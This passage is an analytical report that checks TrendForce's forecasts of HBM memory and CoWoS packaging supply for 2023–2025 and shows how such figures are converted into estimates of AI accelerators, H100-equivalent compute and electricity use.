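| May 2024 | Demand | nearly 200% |

The first forecast comes from TrendForce's *AI and HPC Demand Set to Boost HBM Volume by Almost 60%*, which put demand at 290 million GB in 2023. The jump from 30% to 105% two months later mixes demand with supply, but TrendForce also published the gap between them in August. It expected supply to fall 2.4% short of demand in 2023 and to exceed it by 0.6% in 2024. If both percentages are shares of demand, they give the growth in demand:

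2.05 × 0.976 ÷ 1.006 − 1 ≈ 99%

TrendForce had therefore roughly tripled its forecast for demand growth over the summer of 2023. Most of the apparent revision was real.

The two forecasts from 2024 are harder to reconcile. If supply and demand were nearly equal in 2023, supply growth of 260% and demand growth of 200% would leave a surplus of about 20%. Yet TrendForce was describing a shortage at the time, and its *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) reported that buyers were accepting higher prices. TrendForce may have lowered its view of the market between March and May, or its supply figure may include memory that customers had not yet approved.

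The June 2023 forecast of 30% growth from 290 million GB implies 377 million GB for 2024. The March 2024 growth rate, applied to the same base, gives 1,044 million GB. A later figure attributed to TrendForce is 12,200 million gigabits, up 287% on 2023. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, that is 1,525 million GB, four times the June 2023 forecast.

The origin of the 12,200 and 287% figures is unclear, so they deserve less weight than the dated forecasts, but their scale is plausible. TechInsights' *Memory Market Outlook* estimated that HBM demand grew by 150% in 2023 and by more than 200% in 2024. Those rates would raise the roughly 181 million GB that TrendForce's June 2023 figures imply for 2022 to at least 1,360 million GB in 2024. The 12,200 and 287% figures imply about 394 million GB in 2023, a third more than the 290 million TrendForce had forecast. As with CoWoS, the forecast probably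 started from too low a base and then added too little growth.

TrendForce's revenue forecast was also much too low. In August 2023 it expected HBM revenue of $8.9 billion in 2024. In March 2024 it expected about $16.9 billion, or 20.1% of a forecast $84.2 billion in DRAM revenue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "HBM Share in DRAM Sales to Rise to 20% This Year"*. Almost all of the increase came from a higher forecast of the number of bits, as the implied rise in the average price per bit fell only from 11% in the August forecast to 8% in the March one.

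Micron's estimates of the market's size agree with the higher figure. It put the 2024 market at $16 billion in December 2024 and at about $18 billion the following June, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. These estimates come from one of the three suppliers and are not audited. Spread over 12,200 million Gb, they imply an average price of $1.31–1.48 per gigabit. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that TrendForce gives an average of $1.67 per gigabit for 2026. At that price, the same bits would bring in about $20 billion. Each of these totals is around twice the August 2023 forecast.

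### HBM in 2025

At least one of TrendForce's forecasts for 2025 erred in the other direction and was too high. In May 2024 it expected HBM to rise from 5% of all DRAM bits that year to more than 10% in 2025. In September it kept the 10% figure in *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024), but warned that production of HBM3e, the newest generation, might not grow as planned. In *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), it estimated the 2025 share at about 8% and forecast 9% for 2026 and 13% for 2027.

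The most obvious explanation is Samsung's trouble with HBM3e, which was slow to pass Nvidia's validation tests. In September 2024, TrendForce judged that SK hynix and Micron were making faster progress with the 12-layer version. The next month, TrendForce News relayed a ZDNet report that Samsung was slowing its investment until Nvidia confirmed it would buy Samsung's HBM3e. DRAMeXchange found that Samsung began concentrated HBM shipments only towards the end of 2024.

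Samsung then redesigned its HBM3e, and shipments fell sharply in early 2025. TrendForce attributed the 19% fall in Samsung's first-quarter DRAM revenue mainly to this drop and to the loss of direct HBM sales to China. SK hynix overtook Samsung as the largest DRAM maker that quarter. In mid-2025, Samsung had still not passed Nvidia's tests for the 12-layer version, according to TrendForce News.

TrendForce does not name Samsung as the cause of the lower share in its 2026 release, and the arithmetic suggests that the delay is only part of the story. HBM's share also depends on how much ordinary DRAM the makers produce. In TrendForce's *DRAM Suppliers Must Carefully Plan Capacity To Maintain Profitability* (2024), published that November, TrendForce forecast 25% growth in total DRAM bits for 2025. With that growth, HBM's share would change as follows:

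- from 5% to 10% if HBM bits grew by 150%
- from 5% to 8% if HBM bits grew by 100%

In May and July 2024 TrendForce had also forecast that HBM supply would double by 2025. A doubling would produce a share of about 8%. A 10% share would have required considerably more HBM, unless total DRAM output stopped growing. The shares are rounded and the growth in total DRAM is itself a forecast, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, the fall from 10% to 8% does not by itself show that HBM output fell short of expectations.

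Other evidence suggests that 2025 was a strong year for HBM. TrendForce had expected SK hynix's TSV capacity to reach 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and grow by 25% in 2025, which would bring it to 150,000. In October 2025, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) put the company's capacity at 150,000 and raised its forecast for the year's total HBM shipments. Micron's estimate of the 2025 market rose from over $25 billion in September 2024 to about $35 billion in December 2025. Samsung's rivals seem to have made up for much of what Samsung could not sell, though higher prices may explain some of the growth in the market's value.

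The 2026 release also shows why wafer forecasts are a poor guide to bit supply. At the end of 2025, HBM took about 18% of the wafers that the three largest makers put into DRAM production but supplied 8% of the bits, so an HBM wafer yielded about 40% as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer. For 2027, TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of the wafers and supply 13% of the bits. An HBM wafer would then yield about 35% as many bits as an ordinary one, partly because HBM dies are getting larger.

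### How orders, yields and approvals cause errors

Overbooking makes demand look larger than it is. A customer that needs 10,000 wafers and expects to receive only 80% of its order may ask for 12,500. An analyst who takes the order at face value overestimates demand by 25%. When supply improves, the customer cancels the excess, and the analyst may mistake the cancellation for falling demand, an error TrendForce avoided in March 2025.

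Too much caution about overbooking can lead readers to underestimate supply growth. In August 2023, TrendForce forecast growth of 105% and warned about inflated orders, but seven months later it raised its forecast to 260%. The warning was reasonable, but anyone who lowered the first forecast because of it would have been further from the revised figure.

Forecasts also depend on yields. A forecast that assumes last year's yield is too low if makers improve quickly and too high if they change products. In May 2024 TrendForce put the yield of HBM3e's stacking process at only 40–60%. At 60%, the same wafers would produce 50% more stacks than at 40%. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024), published two weeks later, gave HBM yields of around 50–60%. Earlier generations had taken at least two quarters to reach stable yields, and makers had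 to start learning again when customers moved from 8 to 12 layers.

Until Nvidia approves a supplier's HBM stack, the supplier's production lines add nothing to the memory available for Nvidia's accelerators, regardless of their capacity. In September 2024, TrendForce reported that Samsung planned to expand its TSV capacity from 120,000 to 170,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but said the full expansion depended on approval. In March 2025, TrendForce still described Samsung's progress as slower than expected, according to TechPowerUp. An early approval would have raised supply suddenly, because much of the equipment was already in place.

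Memory makers can also respond to a delay by reassigning capacity. In *DRAM Output Projection for 2025 Has Undergone Upward Revisions* (2024), TrendForce warned that some makers might return underused HBM lines to ordinary DRAM. This would reduce HBM's share of DRAM bits by lowering HBM output and raising total DRAM bit output.

By 2026 the makers had a different reason to switch. TrendForce estimated that from the first quarter a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of standard server memory, so their choice for 2027 would depend on the HBM prices they could negotiate. In November 2026 TrendForce expected those prices to rise by 122% in 2027, according to Sean. It also expected Samsung and SK hynix to expand their combined TSV capacity by about 42% by the end of that year, and CoWoS-type packaging capacity to grow by about 83%. If both forecasts hold, memory is more likely than packaging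 to limit the supply of accelerators in 2027.

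## How the figures are turned into forecasts of computing power

Forecasters often start from packaging, because almost all of the leading accelerators passed through TSMC's CoWoS lines between 2023 and 2025. They estimate the number of chips and then multiply by the performance of each:

accelerators = annual CoWoS wafers × designer's share × packages per wafer × yield

computing power = accelerators × performance per accelerator

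The designer's share is the fraction of the wafers that one company, such as Nvidia, uses. Packages per wafer is the number of interposers that fit on one CoWoS wafer, and yield refers to packaging, not to processor dies. The usual unit of performance is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates it by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

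### Worked examples for 2024 and 2025

De Vries-Gao's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper on AI's electricity use, supplies most of the inputs for 2024. It combines analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 327,400 CoWoS wafers that year and that Nvidia used 48% of them, or about 158,000. At most 43,000 of those wafers went to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and the rest went to Hopper, which includes the H100.

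For 2025, Epoch AI's methodology for its chip component estimates (2026) gives TSMC's CoWoS capacity as 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the start of the year and 65,000–75,000 at the end. If capacity rose evenly between the midpoints of these ranges, TSMC could process 645,000 wafers during the year. In March 2025 TrendForce expected Nvidia to account for more than 60% of CoWoS demand, and 60% of 645,000 is 387,000, close to the 380,000 wafers Weng forecast for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

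| | Hopper, 2024 | Blackwell, 2024 | Blackwell, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers | 115,000 | 43,000 | 387,000 |
| Packages per wafer | 29 | 14 | 14 |
| Yield | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Accelerators | 3.30 million | 0.54 million | 4.88 million |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 3.3 million | 1.4 million | 12.2 million |

The 90% yield is an assumption. Epoch AI puts yields at 95–99% for the older CoWoS process and somewhat lower for the version Blackwell uses. The performance ratio comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario.

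In these examples, the number of accelerators rises by 27% in 2025, while computing power grows 2.6-fold. A Blackwell package uses about twice as much wafer area as a Hopper package but is 2.5 times as powerful. One wafer therefore yields about 29 H100-equivalents if used for Hopper or 32 if used for Blackwell, so nearly all the growth in computing power comes from the additional wafers.

Nvidia's sales provide a check on the 2024 result. Epoch AI's chip sales methodology puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products at $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Subtracting about 3% for software and cloud services, and dividing the rest by Epoch AI's estimated prices for each type of chip, gives about 4.0 million accelerators, compared with 3.8 million from the packaging formula.

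However, about a million of the chips sold in 2024 were H20s, a much weaker version of Hopper for the Chinese market. The table counts each as a full H100. Excluding them would lower the 2024 total from 4.7 million H100-equivalents to 3.7 million, and the true figure is probably closer to 3.7 million.

The 2025 result looks somewhat high. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but he counted the two processor dies in each package separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Chips sold by then had entered packaging by about the end of August. With the inputs above, Nvidia would have started packaging about 3.5 million by that date. Some of the wafers went to Hopper chips instead, including around 700,000 H200s that Nvidia still held at the end of the year. Allowing for those H200s lowers the estimate to about 3.2 million.

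### Which inputs matter most

A 10% change in any input changes the result by 10%, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others.

| Change to the 2025 example | Accelerators (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Low or high capacity estimates (600,000 or 690,000 wafers) | 4.5 or 5.2 | 11.3 or 13.0 |
| Year-end capacity × 12 (840,000 wafers) | 6.4 | 15.9 |
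| Nvidia's share 50% | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| 7 packages per wafer | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Yield 80% or 99% | 4.3 or 5.4 | 10.8 or 13.4 |
| Performance 10% higher, as in Nvidia's rack systems | 4.9 | 13.4 |

The 50% share is the low end of TrendForce's April 2024 forecast that Nvidia would need more than half of the capacity planned for 2025. Capacity, the input that TrendForce forecasts, causes only moderate error once the year is over, unless someone multiplies the year-end monthly figure by twelve. The number of packages per wafer can cause much larger errors.

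De Vries-Gao used 7 Blackwell packages per wafer as a cautious alternative to Morgan Stanley's estimate of 14. Later evidence favours the higher figure. At 7 per wafer, Nvidia could have packaged only about 1.9 million Blackwells in time to sell them by October 2025, well short of the 3 million it sold.

Press reports have also confused CoWoS wafers with the wafers on which TSMC makes processor dies. Roughly 60 H100-sized dies fit on a processor wafer, before removing defective ones, but only 29 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer because it also has to hold the memory stacks beside each processor. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands*, used a figure of about 60 GPUs per CoWoS wafer and concluded that 10,000 extra wafers would mean 600,000 more GPUs, when they would produce about 290,000.

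The mistake is easy to miss because Epoch AI and Dean both assume 28 *working* H100 dies per processor wafer, which happens to be close to the 29 packages per CoWoS wafer. If the yield of processor dies improved, the number of working dies per wafer would rise, but the number of packages per CoWoS wafer would not change.

An earlier calculation by de Vries-Gao, published as Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, erred in the other direction. It assumed 9 H100s per CoWoS wafer, a figure from the Korean trade publication TheElec, and multiplied a year-end capacity of 40,000 wafers a month by twelve to get 480,000 wafers for 2024. The first assumption cut the result by about two thirds and the second raised it by almost half, so the errors partly cancelled out. The calculation gave a maximum of 4.3 million H100s, whereas the later paper's inputs would give 9.5 million if every wafer went to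 Hopper chips. The appendix credits the 40,000 figure to TrendForce, but it came from a TrendForce News article that relayed MoneyDJ's numbers.

### Checking the result against memory

Memory gives a second limit on the number of accelerators:

maximum accelerators = HBM shipped ÷ HBM per accelerator

*How AI Growth Will Drive HBM Demand Beyond 2025* (Wang, 2025), a presentation by a TrendForce analyst, gives the firm's later estimate of HBM shipments in 2024 as 1,525 million GB. That is enough for 19 million accelerators with 80 GB each, as in the H100.

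Nvidia sold about 4 million accelerators in 2024, and Wang estimated that its chips accounted for 61% of HBM demand. At 80 GB each, Nvidia's chips would have contained about 320 million GB, which implies about 525 million GB for all the accelerators sold that year, roughly a third of what the memory makers shipped. The table shows how much of the difference each explanation could cover.

| 2024 | HBM (million GB) |
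|---|---|
| Accelerators sold, at 80 GB per Nvidia chip | 525 |
| Larger memories | up to about 350 |
| Delay between assembly and sale | about 170 |
| Samsung's exports to China in December | about 110 |
| Unexplained | about 370 |
| Total shipped | 1,525 |

Larger memories are the biggest known factor. The H200 has 141 GB, the H20 usually 96 GB and the B200 192 GB. The figure of 350 million GB is probably too high, because it was calculated as if every full-strength Hopper sold in 2024 were an H200.

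Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into a package about eight weeks before Nvidia or another company sells the chip. Because HBM use was growing quickly, this delay meant that far more HBM was inside unsold chips at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. The estimate of 170 million GB is based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures, adjusted for the delay, and on the assumption that HBM use in late 2023 was similar to that in early 2024.

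Chinese companies were also stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent them around 7 million stacks that month. At 16 GB each, those would hold 112 million GB.

That leaves nearly a quarter of the year's HBM unexplained. Wang observed that AI chip makers tend to buy more HBM than they use to secure supply. This may explain much of the gap, but Wang gave no quantity. Some memory is also lost when packaging fails, and TrendForce's shipment total or the estimate of chips sold could be wrong. Dividing HBM shipments by memory per chip therefore gives a ceiling on production, and for 2024 the ceiling was several times too high to serve as a forecast.

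Memory was still a looser limit than packaging in 2025. Wang forecast HBM shipments of 23,700 million gigabits that year, with 68% going to Nvidia. That would be enough for 7.0 million Blackwells with 288 GB each or 10.5 million with 192 GB, while the packaging formula gives 4.9 million. But Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US chip designers' share of HBM by value rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, so anyone forecasting later years has to give memory at least as much weight as packaging.

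### Published forecasts that use packaging or memory

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) used growth in CoWoS capacity to estimate how large AI training runs could become. Recent and planned expansions ranged from 30% to 100% a year, so Epoch AI assumed that GPU production would grow at a rate within that range. It then adjusted for better chips, the division of chips among companies, and the share of chips used to run trained models. Its median estimate was that there would be enough chips in 2030 for a training run on 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

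Compounding explains much of that range. Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies production by about 5, and growth of 100% a year multiplies it by 64. An error of a few thousand wafers in the starting capacity has much less effect. Epoch AI took its growth rates mainly from TSMC, SK hynix and AMD. It also cited an unnamed analyst firm's forecast that HBM volume would grow 45% a year, so any use of TrendForce's data is indirect or unstated.

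Dean's forecast for AI 2027 also started from packaging and HBM. Dean assumed that capacity for both would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.65 times a year. Multiplying this by a yearly improvement in chip efficiency of 1.35 times gives total growth of about 2.25 times a year. On that basis, the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

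Dean cited growth forecasts from TSMC and SK hynix but named no source for a report that packaging capacity had grown 2.5-fold in 2024. That equals the 150% increase TrendForce had forecast, so the number may have come from TrendForce originally. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's forecast, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's database showed more than 15 million in early January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dean's forecast was fairly close, though perhaps a little high. Epoch AI's figure is itself an estimate, since nobody has counted the chips. Epoch AI also estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, considerably faster than Dean assumed for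 the following years.

De Vries-Gao converted chip production into electricity demand instead of computing power. The chips that Nvidia and AMD made in 2023 and 2024 had a combined power rating of 3.8 gigawatts (GW). De Vries-Gao scaled this up to 6.7 GW to include other companies' share of CoWoS, and to 12.0 GW to include the rest of each server. Assuming 65% utilisation and adding 20% for cooling and other overheads gave 9.4 GW. Without the other companies' chips, the result was 5.3 GW.

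The scaling for other companies is the weakest step, because it assumes that Google's chips use as much power per CoWoS wafer as Nvidia's. De Vries-Gao drew the capacity figures from several analysts and checked the growth in those figures against TSMC's statement that capacity had more than doubled in 2024. The paper's main reference list cites TrendForce only for the utilisation rate, through a TrendForce News article.

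In its 2026 estimates, Epoch AI reverses the packaging formula by adding unsold stock to chip sales and calculating how many wafers those chips needed. It estimates Nvidia's total at about 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 377,000 in 2025. JP Morgan's estimate for 2024 is similar, at 192,000, and both are well above de Vries-Gao's 158,000.

These estimates cite TrendForce's data, along with figures from the trade site SemiWiki, for TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's first version found that the four largest designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and its newer method gives about 87%. Epoch AI tests its results by varying the uncertain inputs thousands of times. The first version varied each input independently, so its ranges may be too narrow if several inputs are wrong in the same direction. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI recommends relying more on annual totals than on quarterly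 ones.

### TrendForce's estimate of A100s needed in 2025

In June 2023, TrendForce estimated computing needs directly. It assumed that in 2025 there would be 5 large generative AI products comparable to ChatGPT, 25 medium-sized ones like the image generator Midjourney, and 80 small ones. Together they would need at least 145,600 to 233,700 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Epoch AI counted about three A100s as one H100 in its 2024 work on scaling, so TrendForce's range equals roughly 49,000 to 78,000 H100-equivalents. The 15 million H100-equivalents installed by the start of 2026 were about 190 to 310 times as many. Dean reports that xAI alone already had a cluster of 200,000 H100s.

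TrendForce's estimate was a minimum for an assumed list of products, so it isn't a failed forecast of installed computing power. The total stock also includes chips for research, recommendation systems and many products outside the list. Nvidia had probably sold at least 750,000 A100s by the end of 2022, according to a conservative estimate by Epoch AI. That is three times the top of TrendForce's range. TrendForce also forecast nearly 1.2 million AI servers for 2023 in the same release, so it can't have meant 233,700 GPUs as a world total.

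Nobody can test the minimum, because TrendForce did not publish how many GPUs it assumed for each product or whether those counts included GPUs for training. But it was far too low as a guide to how much hardware companies would buy.
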